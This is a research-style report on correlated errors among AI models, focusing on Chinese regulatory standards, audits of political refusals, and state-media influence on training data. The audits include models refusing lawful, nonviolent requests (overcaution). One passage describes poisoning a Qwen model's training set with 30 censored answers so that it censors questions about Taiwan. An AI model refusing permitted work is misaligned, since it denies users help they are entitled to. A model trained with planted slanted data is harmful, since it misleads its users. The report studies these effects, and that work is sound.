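In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) come closer to separating agreement from error. They had ten models from ten developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and Moonshot, choose between two applicants for a job. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, but kept the qualifications the same. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

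By this measure, ten models choosing at random would exclude about 1% of applicants. The raw models excluded 5.6%, and the finished models, which had been trained further as assistants, excluded 17.3%. Most of that increase seems to come from the finished models agreeing more about who is better qualified, which is what an employer would want.

But the finished models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications, so agreement about qualifications can't explain the gap. Eight of the ten models became less favorable to older applicants after the further training, though Alibaba's Qwen did not. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions Bone and colleagues also tested, the age bias grew mainly during training on example answers. Similar tuning may therefore lead separate developers' models to misjudge the same people, even if the models did so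 less before tuning.

### Does monoculture leave more people without a job?

Screening results exaggerate the effect on employment, because employers still have positions to fill. Monoculture changes who goes without a job, but Peng and Garg (2023) point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that if 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, 500 will miss out whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

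Using the same model at every firm can benefit applicants on average. If all firms use the same scores, an applicant with a high score gets offers from every firm and can take the best one. With separate scores, the offers are spread over more people, who each have fewer to choose from. When Kim and colleagues added a limited number of jobs to their simulation, successful applicants got the jobs they liked best when all the firms used one model.

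A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made applicants about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. This matters because people with more money or time can usually apply to more places.

When every firm uses the same score, one mistake can shut a strong applicant out everywhere. With many independent evaluations, at least one firm will almost certainly recognize that applicant, so in Peng and Garg's model nearly all the jobs go to the best people. Language models from different developers fall between these cases because their errors are partly correlated. Peng and Garg say that their results do not address the risk of spreading a bias against a whole group.

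Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the risk of exclusion is no reason to prefer separate algorithms in hiring. They argue that if firms hire everyone whose score passes a fixed threshold, separate algorithms get more people hired, but only because this assumption creates extra jobs.

### Policing and censorship

A fixed threshold is much more realistic for flagging messages or suspects, because a government doesn't have to stop after flagging a set number. With a fixed threshold, the argument that the same number of people lose out either way no longer holds.

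Another difference is that one acceptance is enough for a job applicant, while one flag can be enough to get someone in trouble. Suppose three agencies each use a model that wrongly flags 5% of harmless people. If the errors are independent, at least one agency flags 14% of harmless people, but all three flag only about one in 8,000. If the errors overlap completely, all three agencies flag the same 5%. When a single flag leads to punishment, correlated errors therefore harm fewer people, though every agency flags those people. When punishment requires all three agencies to agree, almost no harmless people are punished if the errors are independent.

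If each police agency can question only 100 people a week, the total is fixed, as it is with jobs. But someone who takes a job usually leaves the market, while someone questioned by one agency can still be questioned by another. Three agencies with the same ranking might all question the same 100 people, while agencies with unrelated rankings might question nearly 300 different people. The benefit that Peng and Garg found for applicants doesn't carry over, because nobody gains from choosing which agency questions them.

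If a model mistakes someone's satire for incitement and the appeal goes to another model, correlated errors make the appeal more likely to fail. The same person may also need to appeal repeatedly. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages overall but 20% of harmless satire, and errs independently on each message. Someone who sends ten ordinary messages then has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, while a satirist who sends ten has about an 89% chance.

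## What political requirements must every public Chinese model meet?

Chinese developers must all follow the same rules requiring a model's output to conform to the state's political line. If these rules lead Qwen and DeepSeek to misjudge the same messages, a government gains less by switching between them.

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism and harmony. The Measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. They also ban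 "fake and harmful information". They don't define harm to the nation's image, so developers have to guess what it covers, such as whether it includes jokes about a minister.

Every public service must follow these content rules. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), the internet regulator. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the case.

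### From political rules to pass marks

The Measures contain no pass marks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied them in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), which called on developers to submit an assessment report when they filed. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), is a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025.

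Both versions list the same 31 risks, most of which are not political. Eight concern core socialist values and closely follow the Measures' list of banned content. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

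The standard is formally voluntary, since a catalog lists the State Administration for Market Regulation's text as recommended. But its stated purpose includes supporting filing and testing, so a developer releasing a chatbot has good reason to meet it. Most of the numbers are in an appendix of reference methods, and only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers also appear in the main requirements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which published an English translation, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its developers compete fiercely.

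### What a developer does before release

The developer must sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and must leave the source out if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", mainly meaning that it contains one of the first 29 risks. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit. It then filters the remaining data with keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) or manual checks. Foreign data is allowed in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, deals specifically with training data, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text.

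The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, including 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each type of discrimination. The developer should update it at least once a week.

People also label examples that teach the model to respond safely, and a second person must approve every such label. During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's output as one of the main measures of its quality.

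The developer then writes three sets of test questions and updates them at least monthly. One has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The third set must cover China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China. But the standard doesn't define refusal, so an evasive reply might count as an answer.

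| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
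| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% pass rate applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so a developer can't meet it just by putting a filter between the model and the user. The standard also recommends using risky test questions to improve the model, and doesn't require the developer to keep those questions out of the final test. A high score may therefore partly reflect training on the same questions.

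Under TC260-003, developers could assess their own models or hire someone else to do it. For a self-assessment, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for its safety and legal parts had to sign the report. Companies file through the local office of the internet regulator. In Beijing, officials offer applicants one-on-one guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

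Some regions also provide shared tests. 南方+'s *广东：已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (2026), a news report from Guangdong province, describes a joint laboratory with a testing system and about a million questions. The system is used for companies' own checks, verification of filings and later inspections.

### Must a service use an approved foundation model?

TC260-003 required a provider that built on another company's foundation model to use one that the company had already filed. The current standard has no such clause, and the Measures require only that foundation models come from lawful sources. The current standard also omits an earlier ban on training with information that China blocks online, though the filtering rules probably still exclude much of that information.

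The filing system nevertheless favors approved models. If an application directly calls a filed model, its provider only has to register it with the local regulator. *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a November 20 notice from the national regulator, 国家网信办, reminds providers to display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use. A buyer can use that information to check whether two applications run on the same model.

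By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 applications. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

The 1,245 services run on fewer than 1,245 separately trained foundation models. Guangdong accounts for 195 of the filings, about four-fifths of them from small and medium-sized companies. 南都大数据研究院's *195款备案大模型，藏着广东“AI生态雨林密码* (2026), a local newspaper's research report, describes a division of labor in which companies such as Tencent and vivo develop foundation models while many smaller ones adapt models to particular industries. It gives no figure for how many of the adapted models were built from the same foundation model, but two filed models from different companies could have been.

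New rules in 2026 mainly extended this system to more kinds of service. GMT8 Press's *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that five departments issued measures in April for AI services that imitate human interaction. The measures took effect in July, when the regulator also announced seven filings for services that run on phones, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

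In July the regulator published a revised draft of its general rules for internet services, a broader change that is still a proposal. According to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft would require online services, and the officials who supervise them, to uphold Communist Party leadership and follow core socialist values. It also has a new section on AI, with rules on labeling generated content and against using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online.

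### Do the rules bind a police system?

The Measures probably don't apply to a system that the police use only internally. They cover services offered to the public and expressly exempt companies, research institutes and similar bodies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list doesn't name the police or ministries, but it ends with "etc.", and the general limit to public services would exclude an internal system anyway.

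The technical standard has the same limit. Its list of uses that need protection suited to the level of risk includes "public security" and "social governance", which TC260-003 did not list, but the standard sets no separate tests for them.

A model that a company runs on its own servers for a ministry is a less certain case. The Measures treat companies that offer models through programming interfaces as providers, but don't specify whether a private contract with one ministry counts as serving the public.

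Other rules may apply to officials. *如何接入AI服务有规定！政务App强制国标征求意见* (袁, 2026) describes a draft mandatory standard for government mobile apps, published in June. It would require agencies to label AI-generated content, block unapproved external tools and keep full records of users' questions and the model's responses. These provisions would make mistakes easier to investigate, but they don't specify how a model should judge a message.

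A system that the Measures don't cover may still behave like one they do. A ministry would probably adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch, and the developer may already have tuned that model for public release. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a filter on the provider's servers affects only that provider's service, whereas restrictions in the weights are present in every copy. Their experiments couldn't distinguish server filters from restrictions in the weights, although some political restrictions also appeared in models with downloadable weights.

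Inheritance isn't certain, however. The Measures don't mention publishing weights, so a developer could release a version it hasn't tuned for filing. A ministry with its own labeled messages could also retrain the model, though it would have to know which behaviors to remove.

A ministry also learns very little from a model's filing about how well the model screens messages. The tests check whether the model's own writing is acceptable, not whether it judges other people's writing correctly. If the model wrongly passes a message, its answer, "pass", still contains no banned content. The standard calls for developers to improve accuracy but sets no minimum.

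### How common rules could cause common errors

The requirements can most directly cause models to share failures by making developers remove the same data. The 5% rule applies to whole sources, so if 6% of a website is unacceptable, the developer must exclude the other 94% too. If two developers exclude the same websites, both models may have little information about the same people and events, and fail to recognize allusions to them.

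Suppose 2% of messages allude to an event that both developers removed from their data. Each model misjudges half of those messages and 3% of all others, and within each group their errors are independent. Each model is then wrong on 3.9% of messages, and both are wrong on 0.59%, nearly four times the rate expected if their errors were independent overall. If one developer had kept the event in its data and its model misjudged only 3% of the allusions, both would be wrong on 0.12%, which is the rate expected under independence.

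The same rules could also make models better at recognizing banned content. Developers need labeled examples and classifiers for each type of risk, and might use them to teach a model what to flag. That would help most with familiar slogans, and less with new jokes or indirect references that the examples don't cover.

Shared tests may also cause models to fail in the same ways. Knight and Leveson avoided shared tests by giving each program different acceptance cases. In Guangdong, companies can check their models on a shared set of questions. If they keep correcting the models until they pass, the remaining faults may be those the questions don't reveal.

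Developers may also interpret vague rules the same way, as programmers sometimes did with an ambiguous specification. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the current standard, together with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Official guidance can spread one interpretation further and, as Salako and Strigini showed for software teams, can make failures less common overall but more likely to coincide.

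The rules may also push models' errors in the same direction. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer who risks punishment for allowing too much, but not for restricting too much, has reason to be overcautious. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals counters this incentive, but only for the questions in the test. If two models both tend to flag too much, they are more likely to flag the same harmless satire.

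Whether a shared political judgment is an error depends on who is using the model. If Chinese officials want to flag criticism of the Party, two models that flag it are both right by the officials' standard. A foreign government using the same models to find threats of violence would count those flags as shared errors.

### What developers still decide for themselves

The rules leave developers a lot of freedom. The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 of the 10,000 required keywords and 1,130 of the 2,000 questions on risky content. The standard doesn't prescribe the words or questions themselves, and developers also choose their own classifiers and training methods. TC260-003 required providers to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered banned content three times in a row or five times in a day, but the current standard lets each provider choose how many times.

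Even the 5% rule can lead to different training data, because a source can be a website, a data supplier or a public dataset. One developer might assess a website on its own and exclude it, while another gets the same pages in a large dataset that stays below the limit. The second developer must still filter out the unacceptable pages, but can keep the website's other pages.

Two models can also pass the same test with very different mistakes, and the published requirements don't include any measure of the overlap.

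Nobody yet knows how much the common rules add to the existing overlap among models from different countries. Liu and colleagues note that comparing Chinese models with foreign ones can't isolate the effect of regulation, because the models also differ in training data, architecture and tuning.

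## Do Chinese models respond alike to politically sensitive requests?

Shared rules give Chinese developers reasons to build models that behave alike, but only tests can show whether the models do. Audits of these models often fail to separate three kinds of similarity: treating the same topics as sensitive, refusing the same requests, and making the same factual errors. Two models can be similar in one of these ways without being similar in the others. Suppose Qwen and DeepSeek each refuse 30 of 100 questions about protests. Both treat protests as sensitive, but they might refuse the same 30 questions or have no refusals in common. On a question that both answer, one might get the date wrong and the other the death toll.

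### Are the same topics sensitive?

Liu and colleagues tested this in 2026 by writing 72 political requests on 18 topics, such as pension reform and rules for online speech. They set each request in China, in a foreign country and in a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Half of the requests asked for help organizing people, for example in a petition or a one-day strike, and the rest asked for help with research and writing that one person could do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it, and everything requested was lawful and nonviolent.

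The Chinese models were ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues also tested two small downloadable models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the share of English requests that each group openly refused:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
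|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Refusal rates were similar for foreign and fictional places, so the refusals were not a reaction to place names in general. For example, Kimi gave a plan for organizing a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

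The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organizing people than on whether it opposed the government. Across all three settings, the models refused 59.7% of requests to organize people and 32.6% of requests for solo work, a difference of 27 percentage points. The refusal rate was only 15 points higher for requests that opposed the government than for those that supported it. Even among requests that supported the government, the models refused 53.7% of those to rally people and 23.6% of those for solo work. For non-political events such as a charity book drive, organizing raised the refusal rate by only 8 points, so a general reluctance to help with organizing can't explain the difference.

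Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media had similar priorities, leaving much criticism of the government online but removing posts that could help people act together. The models are less selective, since they refused 42% of the solo requests that opposed the government.

Pan and Xu (2026) used a different method in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* and also found that Chinese models share sensitive topics. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and seldom refused questions about historical events, leaders or policies. Pan and Xu report much the same order for the other three Chinese models. Chinese and American models differed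 much less on 30 less sensitive questions.

Together the two studies cover seven Chinese developers, so there is fairly good evidence that these developers' models have sensitive topics in common. But American models also refuse some politically sensitive requests. In Liu and colleagues' test, nearly all the requests they refused were to organize people in China, and the published rates imply that they refused about 45% of those.

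A high refusal rate doesn't by itself indicate Chinese political control, either. Liu and colleagues also tried 58 requests for help with authoritarian abuses such as election manipulation and press censorship. Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max each refused 87.9% of them.

### Do the models refuse the same requests?

The averages for the four Chinese models hide large differences:

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign country | Effect of organizing, all settings |
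|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

Doubao refused most requests wherever they were set. DeepSeek refused almost all requests set in China, whether or not they involved organizing, while Qwen was much more willing to help with solo work than with organizing.

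Liu and colleagues report how often each model refused, but not which requests it refused. Some overlap is unavoidable when refusal rates are this high. Of the 72 requests set in China, DeepSeek refused 65 and Qwen refused 51, so they must have refused between 44 and 51 of the same requests. If their refusals were independent, the expected overlap would be about 46. All four Chinese models must have refused at least 32 of the same requests.

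Qwen would therefore also refuse between 68% and 78% of the requests that DeepSeek refused. But Qwen refused 71% of all requests in this group, so knowing that DeepSeek refused a request may barely help a user predict whether Qwen will. The range is much wider for requests set abroad, because DeepSeek refused eight and Qwen nine, and these could be nearly the same requests or entirely different ones.

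Both models refuse far more often when a request concerns China. Their refusals would therefore have a correlation of about 0.47 over both settings combined, even if they were independent within each, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. A single correlation over a mixture of sensitive and harmless requests would largely reflect the fact that both models received requests on the same topics.

Another comparison seems to show almost no overlap. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored, then gave them to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is also designed to reason before it answers. QwQ clearly refused only 13 of the prompts, most of them about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

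The way Naseh and colleagues chose the prompts exaggerates this contrast. They removed any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored, so R1 scores 100% by design. This excluded any prompt that QwQ would refuse but R1 would answer. If they had instead kept only prompts that QwQ refused, QwQ would have scored 100% and R1 might have looked more permissive.

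The two counts also cover different behavior. In 97.3% of R1's cases, the model gave a stock answer favorable to China, such as a declaration that Taiwan has always been Chinese territory. It openly refused only about 270 prompts. Naseh and colleagues don't say how often QwQ gave stock answers, though they report no strong pattern of censorship.

Still, selection can't explain why QwQ refused so few of these prompts. With the same restrictions as R1, it would have censored most of them, however the researchers had found them. Alibaba and DeepSeek had evidently released downloadable models with very different restrictions. The models' refusals could still be correlated. QwQ refused 0.13% of the prompts that R1 censored. If it refused only 0.01% of similar prompts that R1 answered, it would be 13 times as likely to refuse a prompt that R1 censored, a strong association even though QwQ's refusals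 are very rare.

Models from one developer can differ just as much. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model behind R1, censored 13.4% of the same prompts, but none of the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored more than 0.3%. The version of QwQ on its official website censored much more than the downloadable one. A buyer therefore can't infer how a model will behave from its developer, or even from tests of the same model on another service.

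R1's restrictions could have passed to the smaller models if DeepSeek had included enough censored answers in their training data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 such answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a Qwen model. The model then censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan, and it also censored more answers on other sensitive topics. Distillation can therefore spread political restrictions from one developer's models to another's, but it doesn't always.

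### Why audits give such different rates

Audits of the same model can produce very different figures. When Naseh and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese, R1 censored 99.6% of them. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Twelve requests produced an error or a blank reply. In another 72, the answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although R1's reasoning had mentioned at least one. These 84 cases were 13% of the topics.

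Qiu and colleagues didn't select the topics by how R1 responded, and their method doesn't count a stock answer that mentions the topic. Both differences lower the rate. One developer's 99.6% therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another's 13% unless the same researchers tested both models in the same way.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used one method to test 14 models from many developers, asking about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person was born in China, but Baidu's Wenxiaoyan showed no such pattern. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and GigaChat refused most in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other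 developed countries. Chinese models are therefore not the only ones that are more cautious about politics at home, and not all Chinese models show this caution by refusing.

The language of a request can change how a model refuses as well as how often. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests were deflections, compared with 2% in English. A deflecting model might send the user to official channels or give only heavily qualified help.

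The gap in open refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was 62 percentage points in English and 18 in Chinese. If deflections also count as failures to help, the gap in Chinese was 32 points. The effect of organizing hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues combine the four developers' results in these Chinese-language figures, so it isn't clear whether the models deflect the same requests. Counting only open refusals could also hide a shared failure. If DeepSeek refuses a request and Qwen evades it, only DeepSeek's response counts as a refusal, though neither model properly helps the user.

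### Do they make the same factual errors?

Pan and Xu measured refusals and false answers separately. They put each question to nearly every model in 100 separate conversations. They called a response completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
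|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 9% |
| GPT models | 0–2% | 6–11% |

The two Llama models refused no more than 3%, but Pan and Xu did not assess their accuracy because they sometimes answered in English.

BaiChuan refused most often but had the lowest rate of inaccurate responses among the Chinese models, partly because a model that declines to answer has fewer chances to be wrong. If these percentages include refusals, BaiChuan was completely inaccurate in about 21% of the answers it gave, compared with about 10% for ChatGLM and 34% for DeepSeek.

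Some of the variation may come from regulation. The ChatGLM version predated the 2023 rules on generative AI and refused less often than the three later Chinese models. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, and Pan and Xu don't claim that the rules caused the difference.

Some of the Chinese models' inaccurate responses disputed the premise of the question, some left out essential facts, and others invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Different models would probably invent different facts, which would alert a user who compared their responses, but the user might not notice a problem if two models both left out Liu's imprisonment.

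Noels and colleagues counted an omission of this kind when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it omitted more than most models. The evidence is thin, because in English the models agreed on any involvement with crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China. Wenxiaoyan also gave shorter answers than most, and the models used to set the 80% standard were mostly Western.

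None of these studies reports the error correlation between Chinese models on political content, or how often two of them give the same false answer. Pan and Xu have published their data, as have Noels and colleagues, so researchers could calculate some of this. Pan and Xu's data include up to 100 answers per question, which would allow a rough estimate of how difficult each question is for each model, as Littlewood and Miller's formula requires. But three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the result might not hold for current ones.

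Such a calculation would also need pairs of foreign models for comparison, because models from different developers share errors on ordinary exams too.

### Helping with a protest and recognizing one

A screening model has to recognize a call to protest but doesn't have to help organize it. Liu and colleagues tested recognition separately by asking the Chinese models, in Chinese, to label the same requests by whether they involved mobilizing people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labeled every request, and were correct on 95.2% of the solo requests and 99.8% of the requests to organize.

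The models nevertheless refused many requests that they had labeled as non-mobilizing. In the English test, DeepSeek refused 35% of the requests it had labeled this way in Chinese, Qwen refused 18%, and Kimi refused 8%. These refusals therefore don't come from an inability to distinguish criticism from organizing.

Doubao behaved differently, refusing 61 of 72 attempts to get it to label requests about organizing in China, but only one of the 360 other attempts on political requests. A screening service built on Doubao might therefore return no verdict on the messages Chinese officials would most want to find. The operator would at least see that the verdict was missing, and could probably get one from DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi.

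The labeling test also contains a little direct evidence about shared misjudgments. Liu and colleagues worded the labeling question in two ways and compared the models on the requests that all four had labeled:

| Model | Mistakes on 187 requests, first wording | Mistakes on 183 requests, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 10 |
| Doubao | 11 | 24 |

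Qwen made no mistakes on these requests, so it shared none with the other three models. Kimi and Doubao might have shared many mistakes or none. But the task was easy, because Liu and colleagues wrote the requests from templates that made any organizing explicit and used their own categories as the correct answers. Requests that relied on irony, slang or an allusion to a banned event would be much harder.

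Naseh and colleagues also found that R1 would process text on subjects it refused to discuss. They asked it to summarize and translate 1,965 articles deleted from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship in either task. They had translated the articles into English first, so R1 might handle the Chinese originals differently. Even so, a model's refusals in conversation don't reliably predict how it will handle text that someone else wrote.

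### State media in the training text

Political influence can also enter through the training text without any developer intending it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found more than 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

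Waight and colleagues also tested whether American companies' models had memorized such material. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Meta's Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. A version trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about the same subjects from the same dates had a weaker effect, as did training on a random sample of web pages. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was not an autocracy, whereas the original had answered that it was.

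Commercial models show the pattern this experiment would predict. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. With another model as the judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. These figures are evidence of a shared slant but not of shared factual errors, because the judges did not assess whether the answers were true.

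Waight and colleagues also tested the languages of 37 other countries and found that, where the press was less free, answers tended to favor a government more in its own country's language. They believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional, and Fortune (2026) reports no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American models.

Replacing a Chinese model with an American one therefore doesn't remove every influence of Chinese state media, especially when the messages are in Chinese. Messing, one of Waight's co-authors, repeated the main tests on current models and found that they had memorized considerably more state-media phrases than the older ones. All of them still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Of the nine models that Messing compared directly, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favorable to China in both languages.

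## Would switching model families protect a government from its models' mistakes?

Switching model families protects a government only from the mistakes its new model doesn't repeat. The number of mistakes it avoids depends on what caused them and which models the government is willing to use.

### Which models do Chinese agencies use?

The use of DeepSeek's models is the best documented. The company released its R1 model in January 2025, and local governments and businesses began deploying it within weeks, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. In February, Hangzhou announced that R1 was helping process data in its "City Brain", a platform that combines information from across the city. ASPI found that many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. Police in Weiyuan County, in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could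 analyze suspects' movements and vehicles.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a profile of AI in the country's criminal justice system, describes two provinces where police use DeepSeek for prediction. In Yunnan, they combine data on past incidents and population movements to forecast risks, such as a higher risk of theft in a shopping district during holidays. In Hubei, they search incident reports, case files and complaints to government hotlines for early signs of trouble.

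Some of these accounts may be exaggerated. ASPI warns that both agencies and vendors have a motive to inflate what their systems can do. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that most police applications were still pilots in October 2025, and that police mostly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. But its source for the claim about basic tasks is a book from 2024, before R1 existed, so it is uncertain what officers do with the model from day to day.

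Courts use a wider mix of systems. Shenzhen's intermediate court built its trial assistant on a model from the Supreme People's Court. Shanghai's high court worked with the company iFlytek to develop a criminal-case system known as 206. iFlytek has designed similar systems for several other provinces. Slides on the website of the Fujian Department of Industry and Information Technology, apparently from Alibaba Cloud, describe a court assistant that reads case files and drafts documents. It runs on Tongyi, Alibaba's Chinese name for its Qwen models.

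Chinese agencies can therefore choose between DeepSeek and Qwen, but there is much less evidence that any agency runs both on the same cases. The closest example is the military. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a summary of a congressional report, describes procurement records in which the military sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system. The military has also explored using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated networks for software development and AI agents. But it may have given each model different work.

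Some government platforms make it easy to change models. The Ministry of Emergency Management's model relies on a Baidu platform that accepts DeepSeek as well as Baidu's own Ernie, as Du (2025) reports in *应急管理“久安”大模型2.0升级多项核心能力*. The platform in the Fujian slides offers Tongyi, DeepSeek and other models, along with automated and human evaluation. An agency could use such a platform to find out which model is more accurate, but accuracy scores alone wouldn't show whether two models miss the same cases.

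The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning agency, list "cross-verification across multiple models" among the ways to prevent false output. The passage is about services for the public and businesses, such as automated question answering, and it doesn't explain how to choose the models or how to measure the overlap in their errors.

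The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *上海市公安局执法办案管理系统（2026年升级改造）* specifies a case-management system with a legal language model. The model is supposed to find contradictions in interview records and suggest penalties, among other tasks. The requirements for the model don't specify a model family or oblige the supplier to compare different models' errors.

No Chinese agency appears to have published such a comparison. Police and military bodies might well keep one secret, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

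The guidelines also favor using fewer models. Counties should in principle use the same models as the government above them instead of building their own. This would spread one model's mistakes across a whole province, and switching models would replace them everywhere at once with the new model's mistakes. In practice, counties may use a wider variety of models. Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* that Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out. But a better model in the next county would do little to help someone whom the local police's model misjudges.

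There is even less evidence about other authoritarian governments. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes widespread adoption of downloadable Chinese models around the world, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers their distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence. Authoritarian states also trade in surveillance technology, as Dergacheva (2026) discusses in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*. Some of their police forces or censors could plausibly use Qwen or DeepSeek, but there is little public evidence that any particular one does.

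### Which mistakes would a switch remove?

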